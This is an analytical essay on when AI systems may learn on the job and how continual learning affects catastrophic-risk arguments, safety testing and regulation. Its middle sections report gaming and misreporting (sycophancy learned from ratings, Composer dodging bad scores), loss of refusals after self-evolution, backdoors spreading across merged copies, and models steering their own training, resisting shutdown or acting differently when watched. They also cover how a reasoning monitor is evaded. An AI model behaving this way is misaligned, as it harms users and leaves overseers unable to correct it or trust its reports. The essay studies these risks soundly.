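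| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research, with flexible learning soon after | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | Open |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that starts from automated AI research | 10–20% within three years | Open |

In June 2025 Patel and Kokotajlo agreed on when AI would handle long tasks. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, about a week's work for a competent manager. Kokotajlo thought this roughly matched a milestone in his own scenario, a superhuman programmer, which he expected in early 2028. Patel then allowed four more years for learning on the job, while Kokotajlo allowed less than one.

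A median also hides a lot of uncertainty. Patel describes AGI dates as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. He gives no figure for the spread. Suppose his forecast for learning on the job has the same shape, with a median of $m = 7$ years from June 2025 and a spread of $\sigma = 1$. Then the probability of arrival within $t$ years is

$$P(T<t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t-\ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

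where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives a 24% chance by the end of 2028, the same chance that it takes until after mid-2039, and a single most likely moment, at $m e^{-\sigma^2}$, in early 2028. Someone with a 2032 median can therefore take 2028 quite seriously, as Patel said he did.

Patel's own date has probably moved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, and a superintelligence could presumably learn to edit his videos. He still thinks current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. A year earlier, though, he found it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem of learning. He now seems to find this more credible, since the 2030 date comes from an essay about AI systems that improve AI systems.

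### The forecast that has come due

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic gave the earliest date. By early December 2026, products on the lower rungs had improved. The "active memory" in Meta's model is on rung 2, going by SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, which describes no change to the weights.

The start-up Trajectory offers something closer to rung 3. Inc. Russia reports that clients connect Trajectory's platform to an open model and to their own work applications. The platform collects data on how well the model does, then retrains it automatically. Two clients, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. The founders say that people stay in control of the training, which they regard as the critical difference between their approach and recursive self-improvement.

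The leading laboratories also released new models in November. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. In *AI #197*, he judges that Astra became more intelligent but less useful in many ways. No leading laboratory appears to have claimed that any of these models keeps updating its weights by learning from its users' work. Patel still treated continual learning as a future event in his August predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, and in November Kokotajlo listed data inefficiency among the limits of current systems.

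So Douglas was wrong if he meant rung 4. If he meant that models would remember their users and improve through frequent retraining, he was arguably right, although both kinds of product already existed in some form when he spoke. A laboratory might also have a solution that it hasn't released. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before the public could, and with a similar delay, a discovery made in autumn 2026 would be announced in spring 2027.

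Patel's December 2025 forecast did better. He expected early versions in 2026 that would count as progress, and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later. Trajectory's platform fits the first part, though it comes from a company with 18 employees rather than a large laboratory.

### Why a few years might be enough

Researchers once treated language as a collection of separate hard problems, such as translating idioms or working out what a pronoun refers to. Larger models trained on more text handled most of them without a special solution for each. In his June 2026 essay, Patel describes the companies' bet that scaling will also overcome data inefficiency and the lack of continual learning, without a special solution for either.

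The precedent is relevant but imperfect. More computing could extract more from the enormous number of pronouns on the internet, but one workplace produces the same small amount of data however large the model is, so scale would have to help by making models learn more from each example. Scaling may also not continue for long. Patel says that the computing power used to train the leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and that limits on chips, electricity and the size of the economy will end this growth around 2030. After that, progress would depend mostly on better algorithms, and he thinks the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply.

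*AI 2027* relies on more frequent training as well as scale. As Kokotajlo explains it, the developer adds another round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, using new data that includes more and more of the model's own work for customers. He calls the version he dated to early 2027 "janky", and more elegant methods replace it by the middle of that year. The early version doesn't require a new kind of network, because the developer only does what it already does more often. On the ladder, this is rung 3 speeding up until users can hardly tell it from rung 4.

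Cursor already exceeds that pace in one narrow product, releasing a new version of Composer every five hours. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect releases to become more frequent elsewhere too, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language news report of their conversation with Patel. They think the interval between releases will shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, and that continual learning will then count as truly solved.

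However, 张 also reports O'Neill's remark that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether developers use fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. RL preserves more, he says, but adds little new knowledge. A model would reach 200 updates in almost four years if it updated weekly, in under seven months if daily, and in about eight days if hourly. O'Neill gave no measurements in that account, but if he is right, the more frequent updates that are supposed to mark success would also make models lose general abilities sooner.

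A developer could cope with this by regularly starting over with a new base model. Millidge says that companies keep building new base models because a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving. A company could update one model daily for four months, then train its successor on everything collected so far. Customers might not notice the switch. This would be expensive, and the successor would lose whatever the old model had learned from data the company wasn't allowed to record, but it would not require a breakthrough.

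Kokotajlo's main argument is that AI systems will first become superhuman programmers, which would speed up work on algorithms, and then automate AI research completely, which would speed it up much more. An idea that people would have found in 2032 might then arrive within months. In his November interview he said that data inefficiency would "melt away" and leave AI systems that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

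### How fast research is speeding up

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how far this has already gone at Anthropic. It put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. These figures come from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. On the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8.

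The report changed several forecasts. Lifland now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, the project's term for a system that can take over AI research, in 2027 rather than about 2030. Everyone in the group thinks it will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They estimate from METR's figures that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of their original scenario. Mowshowitz thinks their forecasts have moved in the right direction but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

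How much closer a speed-up of this size brings learning on the job depends on how much research remains. If Patel's forecast of 2032 was a fair guess for research at its 2025 speed, about 5.5 years of research at that speed would remain in December 2026.

| Speed of research compared with the old rate | Time needed for 5.5 years of research | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.2 years | Early 2031 |
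| 2 times | 2.8 years | Autumn 2029 |
| 3 times | 1.8 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 10 times | 0.6 years | Mid-2027 |

At the measured speed, the solution would arrive about three years before Patel's date of 2032. Kokotajlo expects it within the same year, which would require research to go about ten times as fast, and that acceleration hasn't happened yet. According to 张, the three researchers on Patel's podcast found a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible. Schulman also told Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make him a hundred times more productive, because he soon gets stuck on something else.

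Research on this particular problem may be unusually hard to hurry. To find out whether a method still works after six months in a job, someone has to run it for six months, or find a shorter test that gives the same answer. If a fifth of the remaining work consists of such waiting and the other four-fifths goes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/10}\approx 3.6$$

and even infinitely fast research on the rest would give a factor of only five. The fifth is an assumption, of course. Researchers who found a reliable short test would remove most of the delay.

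Other evidence from inside the companies points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on real internal work to track the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that the company's AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, the length of these tasks grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark and leave out much of the mess of real work. Patel has a closely related worry about skills that nobody can practise in a simulator.

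Naam's evidence doesn't refute METR's, because he used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. A company can also speed up by giving AI many short tasks, but Kokotajlo's argument requires full automation of research, and short tasks don't achieve that. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this is weaker evidence than METR's estimate.

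Erdil doubts the feedback loop. He expects that better AI, with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real data, will probably not speed up research enough to produce years of progress in months. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. The limit on data matters especially for learning on the job. Automated researchers could find a better learning algorithm inside a data centre, but they would still have to wait for customers to supply experience if that is what models lack.

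### Why it might take ten years or more

Patel's first argument for a late date was that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. That argument looks much weaker now, because a year later he wrote that many ideas ought to work, and small experiments had shown models adding a few skills to their weights in succession. The inventors of these methods are still cautious. Transformer reports that when an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, how far it went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it. Karpathy thinks the field needs "three or four or five" more big papers.

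The second argument is about how long new ideas take to develop. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known model to reason at length before it answers. The idea behind it, training a model on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check, looks simple in hindsight. Patel says it still took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1 (it was nearer 18 months, from March 2023 to the preview in September 2024), and he infers that harder ideas will take longer.

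This argument gives an earlier date for continual learning than Patel does. The main experiments with self-distillation date from early 2026, and a lag of two years would put a working product in 2028. Someone who expects a date in the 2030s has to think that nobody has yet found the right idea, or that continual learning is several times harder to make work than reasoning was.

Sample efficiency is the best reason to expect on-the-job learning to take longer. Ryan Greenblatt, who in June 2025 expected AI to transform the world by about 2032, describes learning at work as close to reinforcement learning. People find out from a colleague or from the result whether a piece of work went well, and they change a lot in response to that one case. An AI could also judge its own work and train on those judgements, but it would start learning to exploit the errors in them, and it would learn little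 from each case.

Greenblatt expects automated AI research to come before human-level learning, which fits Kokotajlo's order of events but not his dates. He told Patel that both faults were already shrinking, but nobody has published a curve that a forecaster could extend. Forecasters can argue about where METR's chart of task length leads because it goes back years, but there is no comparable record of how many examples a model needs to learn a new job.

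Schulman describes another way for progress to stay slow. A new model amazes people and some call it AGI, but after a month it starts to feel dumb because they have found what it does badly. He thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. If 2036 turns out to be fairly ordinary, Millidge thinks it will be because models excel at everything people can benchmark, but generalisation and continual learning both prove extremely hard. He considers this unlikely.

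O'Neill's version is the most relevant to the case for automated research. He compares AI to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looked smooth only because engineers kept making separate breakthroughs. If the present recipe falls well short of the best possible learner, going further will require an invention that the AI systems it produces may be unable to make. These systems are good at research with a clear target, but OpenAI had no score to optimise when it decided to train a model to predict the next word, while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games.

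Some parts of learning on the job are easier to measure than others. A benchmark can measure forgetting, so automated researchers could start working on that now. Whether an employee has learned the right thing from a bad week is much harder to score, and a research system that optimised a poor substitute for that score could make rapid progress on the wrong problem.

### What would count as arrival

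A good test would give different results depending on which theory is right, and Patel's video editor example can be turned into one. Several firms that the AI's developer didn't choose would each hire a person and an AI for the same job on the same day, and give both the same feedback. After six months, judges who don't know which is which would compare each one's recent work with its work from the first week. The AI would pass if it had improved as much as the person.

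Each firm should also run a second copy of the AI with frozen weights, its own notes and access to every file. If that copy improves just as much, Amodei and Lambert are right that models can learn a job without changing their weights. If only the copy with changing weights keeps up with the person, Patel is right about what was missing. If neither does, the dates in the 2030s look much more plausible.

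Shorter tests can mislead about learning on the job. Erdil, for example, expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop. A model that did this in unfamiliar games would show a striking ability to learn within a session, but it could forget each game afterwards and still win the next.

Durability needs a separate test, which outsiders could partly observe. A developer would keep one model learning for a year, with daily updates and no new base model, and publish its scores on the original tests each month. The developer would also test the model on facts that changed during the year, such as whether a dental practice that used to close on Wednesdays is now open. By O'Neill's account, today's methods would fail well before the 365th update. If a company stopped building new base models because it no longer needed them, that would be good evidence that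 someone had solved the problem.

Kokotajlo's argument predicts that AI systems will fully automate AI research first and learn on the job soon afterward. If they still can't learn a new job from a few months' experience a year after automating AI research, then faster research could not quickly supply what they lacked. If the automation happens in 2027, as he expects, the result would be known by the end of 2028, the date he originally gave Patel.

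## What continued learning adds to the case for catastrophic risk

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe rarely rely on learning after release. They argue that developers may build systems that plan better than people do, that nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its makers intended, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction, perhaps killing most people. Others worry more about people using a capable system to make weapons or attack computer networks. Either outcome could come from a model that does not learn after release.

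Developers usually answer that they test each model before release. This is reasonable up to a point for a model that doesn't change after release, because the model people use in September is the one that passed the tests in March. Learning on the job undermines this answer for several reasons, which rest on different premises and vary widely in how much evidence supports them.

### Drift after the tests

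The most obvious worry is that a model passes its tests and then changes. This requires that lessons from work affect how the model behaves elsewhere, and that nobody notices in time. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, express it as a comparison. Let $J(A)$ be the share of tasks in which an agent $A$ breaks no safety rule. If $A_0$ is the agent before any learning and $A_K$ the same agent after $K$ updates, learning has made it less safe when

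$$J(A_K) < J(A_0)$$

They study cases in which this happens without an attacker, because the agent was only trying to satisfy its user.

Learning that changes a model's weights can make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves. In one method, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. The problems contained nothing openly harmful, yet every model became less safe. In a 200-step run with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Another model, which had taught itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself.

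Agents can become less safe even when their weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models do harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and keep notes on what worked. When later given harmful requests, all seven carried out more of them with the notes than without, on all three benchmarks.

The team checked whether longer prompts alone could explain this. When the agent kept adding notes as it worked, GPT-4o's rate on one benchmark rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. The notes raised the rate because they recorded how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

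Das and colleagues built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's e-mails, calendar and finances. The agent did five ordinary tasks and could rewrite its own instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched learning off and gave the agent five safety tests. In one case, the agent had written a tool that made hiding personal details optional.

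In the researchers' headline result, the agent that had learned failed 316 of 720 tests, while an otherwise identical agent that hadn't learned failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agent failed, so these figures show only that such failures exist. The gap was much smaller across all the versions of the tests that the search tried, with 1,105 failures in 3,435 attempts for the learning agent and 833 for the other. Even that comparison probably favours the agent that hadn't learned, since the search was looking for failures by the learning agent. In 242 cases, only the agent that hadn't learned failed.

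| Study and agent | What changed | What the test counts | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Notes | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, coding workflow | Order of steps | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o on the web | Notes | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the web | Notes | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
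| Das and colleagues, all versions of the tests | Instructions, memory or tools | Safety rules broken | 24% | 32% |

Some of these agents were already unsafe before they learned anything. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web requests without notes, and the notes raised that by 13 percentage points. The first concern about today's agents should therefore be how they behave at release.

The risk also depends on how often a model is updated. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody catches. With four releases a year, the chance of at least one such fault is $1-0.99^4$, or about 4%. It is 41% with weekly updates and 97% with daily ones. The 1% is invented, and a daily update should carry less risk than a new release because it changes the model much less. But to keep the yearly risk at 4%, the risk per daily update would have to be about 0.01%.

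### From lost restraint to different goals

An agent that no longer refuses harmful requests is more useful to criminals, but it hasn't acquired an aim of its own. The nearest evidence on whether learning could give it one comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Shao and colleagues summarise. After fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, a model misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights, and the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. The result matters for learning on the job if ordinary work contains enough examples of one kind of bad practice, as it might at a firm whose programmers routinely skip security checks.

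In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a theoretical argument about agents that learn mainly by RL and plan ahead. Such an agent judges its plans with a learned value function, the kind of running estimate that Sutskever thinks models need. Training makes the estimate match the real reward in situations the agent has met, but the two can differ in new ones. Normally the agent tries the plan, gets the reward and corrects the estimate, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to copy itself to a computer its developer doesn't control.

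Sutskever gave some grounds for hope when he suggested to Patel that a model's fragile grasp of human values may be another case of poor generalisation. If he is right, a model that could learn a job from a few examples might also keep its values more reliably in new situations. He added that nobody can yet say what better generalisation would do.

Silver and Sutton point out that a fixed system can also be unsafe, because it can become badly suited to a world that changes, for example after a pandemic or an equipment failure. They think an agent that keeps learning could adapt, and could also notice that it was upsetting people and stop.

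### Skills that appear during use

Developers choose a model's safeguards partly based on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions tests for whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model that learns on the job could acquire such an ability after the tests, if its work offers relevant practice and clear enough feedback.

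Little direct evidence supports this argument. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists as a risk that agents that modify themselves could gain abilities beyond their original design, but it does not measure this risk. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) warns that open-ended learning without supervision will bring a further set of severe problems, which some researchers call the "sharp left turn".

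The experiments with notes show something weaker. In Das's tests, the agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that hadn't. Zhao and colleagues found that when notes turned Claude Sonnet 4.5's safe responses into unsafe ones in the household tests, the cause was mainly format in 39% of cases. The notes had shown the agent how to lay out its commands, so it could finish harmful tasks that it had previously bungled. A test of a model without notes can therefore underestimate what the same model will do with them. But notes only help a model use abilities it already has, and a new ability would require a change to the weights.

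Silver and Sutton count the slowness of physical experiments as a natural brake. It would delay an agent learning to make a biological weapon, but it would do little to slow one learning to break into computers. An agent working for a security firm could find out within seconds whether an attack had succeeded, then try again.

### What users reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day.

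The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven cause.

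The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial was bound to be a poor check, because it measured whether people liked the model, which had just learned to please users.

This was periodic retraining, rung 3 on the ladder, which changed the weights. Shao and colleagues found a similar fault in models that were given notes but not retrained. They tested seven leading models on 40 cases they had written in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good ratings at the expense of the user or the company. One model, whose records showed good ratings for reassurance, told a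 patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the notes, no model made such a choice. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the 60% doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real clinic.

In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then refunded a single unreasonable request and received a high rating. That one incident led it to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. When the researchers told models to treat their notes as references rather than rules, the rate of bad choices in the 40 cases fell only from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

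The process that produces flattery and needless refunds could do far more damage with a more capable learner. Byrnes imagines a fitness agent whose reward depends on the user's steps, sleep and heart rate. It could strap his step counter to a paint shaker, drug him to make him sleep, or force him to exercise and stop him from switching it off.

### Can people correct the reward as they go?

Silver and Sutton answer that a wrong reward can be corrected, because users' reports of satisfaction keep adjusting it. In the old example of a system that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth, they argue, people would show concern long before then, and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They accept that this process isn't guaranteed to work, and that people have fewer chances to intervene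 when agents act alone for long periods.

Adjusting the reward function can work only if some setting of it is safe for an agent to maximise and the adjustments reach that setting before the agent can prevent them. Byrnes doubts both. He pictures a reward made from a hundred measurements, with a user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons to change their relative importance. If every combination would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. The buttons don't help either, because the agent could threaten or manipulate the user.

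Byrnes's other objection is that developers won't always be able to fix bad rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off and trying again. He agrees that this works well with current systems. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as another obstacle. It would behave well while people were watching, and developers would stop adjusting its rewards because they saw no reason to continue.

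Byrnes argues persuasively that the proposal lacks a safe reward to aim for, since Silver and Sutton don't describe one. It is less clear that his conclusions apply to the systems companies are likely to build first. He expects agents that learn mostly from rewards to be indifferent to people. Language models, however, pick up much of their conduct by imitating human writing, and he thinks their apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness. A language model that kept learning at work would fall between the two, and his argument would apply more strongly as more of its skill came from rewards. The argument should apply less to self-distillation, which needs no reward, than to RL on users' ratings, though a model could still learn a bad habit from its own notes.

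### One lesson in every copy

If a developer merges what its copies learn, a bad lesson can spread from one workplace to all of them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's August predictions, Patel asks how a company would stop users from planting a malicious inclination or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain signal) in the shared model. Such a lesson would spread only if the merging preserved it and nobody filtered it out.

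Agents are currently poor at filtering out malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn these into tools for their own use. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and 69% of the time after the researchers told it to check for safety first. The models' weights didn't change in this experiment, but an agent that shared its tools with other copies of itself would also have shared the malicious code.

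Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing in some situation. On average 100 will fail, however the failures are related. If $p$ is the chance of failure, $N$ the number of copies and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number of failures is

$$N p (1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the copies fail independently, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10, so more than 200 failures at once would be extraordinarily unlikely. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100. If the copies always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail. Society can absorb a hundred scattered failures much more easily than a simultaneous failure in every hospital and bank.

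Identical copies of a frozen model already tend to fail together, but pooling what copies learn also lets one customer introduce a shared fault after testing. Copies that learned separately and never merged would be less prone to shared failures than today's models, since they would gradually come to differ, as Patel expects. Averaging the weights of many copies might dilute one malicious lesson, just as it dilutes a rare useful one, but a company that found a better way to keep the useful lessons would probably keep the malicious ones too.

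### A model that affects its own training

When a model learns from its work, its behaviour affects how it later develops. A model that wanted to keep its goals could therefore avoid tasks that would change it, or behave as its developer wished only in sessions it expected to become training data. This argument holds only if the model understands how its training works, has goals that extend beyond the current session, and can act on them without anyone noticing.

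Byrnes illustrates the motive with addictive drugs. The brain's reward system would rate such a drug highly, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. Some who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but someone who had designed the reward would see an agent rewriting that reward to suit the goals it already had.

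A model can influence its training without planning to protect its goals. Cursor's Composer did so when it issued invalid commands to avoid bad scores. Ordinary RL had taught it to do this, and in effect it was choosing which of its failures counted. The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested were designed to choose their own practice problems, and they became less safe. Neither case involved a model trying to protect its goals, and the studies of self-updating agents by Shao, Zhao and Das didn't test for that.

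This argument matters for catastrophic risk even though the evidence for it is thin. If more capable versions of a model also became better at steering their own training, a developer's corrections would have less and less effect just when they mattered most.

### Lessons that nobody can read

People can read an agent's notes to find out what it has learned from a month of work. Ryan Greenblatt thought that building on in-context learning might involve something like "neuralese", memory or reasoning in the model's internal numbers instead of words. He thought this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment. Silver and Sutton also concede that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

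To measure how much reading a model's reasoning can help, Das and colleagues trained a monitor on what one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote as it reasoned with and without earlier lessons. Agents with earlier lessons carried an unsupported claim through their reasoning 70% of the time, compared with 43% for agents without them. On reasoning it hadn't seen before, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

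The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A tool can leak private data while the reasoning before its use looks harmless. A lesson in the weights could be hidden in the same way, and would be harder to find, because a programmer can at least read a faulty tool. The monitor also needs access to the reasoning, which some companies hide. The researchers couldn't test the monitor on Grok 4.3 because the model's developer encrypts the full text of its reasoning.

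### Would early failures give enough warning?

Patel's hopeful reply to many of these worries is that the early, imperfect versions he expects would let people see what goes wrong. In his conversation with Sutskever, he argued that people made aircraft and Linux safe mainly by using them, noticing failures and fixing them, rather than by thinking hard about safety.

Sutskever had moved in the same direction. His company originally planned to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first, but he told Patel that he now cared more about releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thinks even people who work on AI can't properly imagine very powerful systems and need to see them. He predicts that once AI feels powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety and governments will want to act. He would also like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though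 he doesn't know how to impose one.

The GPT-4o episode supports Patel, since users exposed the fault within days and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future. Byrnes replies that companies will treat each warning as a bug, train away the visible symptom and move on, leaving the cause in place. He cites the muted reaction to death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to the deceptiveness of OpenAI's o3. Neither behaviour required continual learning. In a comment beneath his essay, Byrnes said he expected companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon with ordinary methods, so he is worried about much more capable systems.

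Patel's comparison works for failures that people can see. A crack in an aircraft's wing is there whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI system that has learned which behaviour gets corrected may act differently when it is watched. Gradual release should therefore help a great deal with flattery, refusals that stop working and leaking tools, and much less with a system of that kind.

### Which arguments need changing weights

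| Argument | Notes only (rung 2) | Periodic retraining (rung 3) | Weights that change during work (rung 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift after the tests | Measured in several studies | Measured in self-trained models | Leaves no finished version to test before the change takes effect |
| New dangerous skills | Better use of existing abilities | Possible, but the developer can test each version | New abilities could appear between tests |
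| Flattery and cheating | Measured, in cases built to tempt the model | Happened with GPT-4o and Composer | Same fault, with less time to notice it |
| One lesson in every copy | Only if agents share notes or tools | Every release reaches all users | Matters if the copies pool their lessons |
| Influence on later training | The agent writes its own notes, which people can read | Happened with Composer, without a plan | The agent's conduct would change it almost at once |
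| Unreadable lessons | Not while the notes are in words | The lesson is hidden, but the developer holds the training data | Strongest here, or with memory in internal numbers |

Drift, flattery and shared faults already occur with notes or periodic retraining, so they don't depend on the forecasts in dispute. A company that never reaches rung 4 will still have to deal with them. The argument about influence on later training depends only on rung 3, but it also assumes a model with lasting goals, which learning on the job doesn't necessarily produce. Only the arguments about skills the developer hasn't tested and lessons it can't read rely mainly on rung 4. They have the least direct evidence, because few such systems exist, but those skills and lessons would also do the most to turn a correctable fault into a catastrophe.

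## What testing and regulation assume about finished models

Developers and lawmakers rely heavily on tests that a developer runs once, before releasing a model with fixed weights. If a model learned every week, most versions people used would have no test results of their own, unless developers changed how they test.

### One report for one version

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing its tests of that version. Outside reviewers also assess particular versions. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report whose argument covered "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". If Opus 4.6 had kept learning on the job, it might have become more capable than the version the argument covered, and METR's opinion would then no longer have applied to it.

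Outside review is also slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A model that learned something every week would have changed 9 to 13 times by the time the second review came out.

Developers' own safety frameworks, which set out when to test a model and what to do if it proves dangerous, have allowed for some change in models. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the same year, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten these documents. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers any update that could plausibly reach a new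 danger threshold, so OpenAI has to guess what an update might do before deciding how thoroughly to test it.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

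Under this definition, weekly lessons would not create a new model. The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time, so a duty triggered only by that step arises once. Other duties continue throughout the model's life. The developer must keep its documentation up to date. If the Commission classes the model as a systemic risk, which it presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

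The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed.

By contrast, a company that changes another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Learning on the job would almost never reach that. At Patel's rate, a year of listening comes to about 5.4 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Computing grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a client would have to train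 the whole model on one employee's year of listening more than 900,000 times. The test also gets worse as the technology improves, because research on sample efficiency aims to have models learn a great deal from very little data.

The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who has modified a model. So if a client's copy runs and learns on the developer's servers, the developer may count as the one modifying it. Ten thousand copies might then legally be the same model, even if each had learned a different job.

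California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each large developer explains in its own published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. It also sends the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from using models internally, by default every three months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as transparency measures that Anthropic has backed. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois measure provides for annual audits.

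### Fifty-three versions in a year

Suppose a developer tests a model and releases it on 1 January, then trains it every week from 8 January on lessons from its work. The 52nd update is on 31 December. By the time an auditor arrives the next day, customers have used 53 versions. They used the version that passed the tests only for the first week, and the auditor sees a version that is one day old.

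| Rule | What it would have required during the year |
|---|---|
| EU, if the developer makes the updates | No new model, but continuous risk assessment and current documentation, with an updated report by July for signatories of the code |
| EU, if a client makes the updates on its own servers | Nothing, unless the updates used a third of the original computing power |
| California's SB 53 | A new transparency report whenever the developer judged a version substantially modified |
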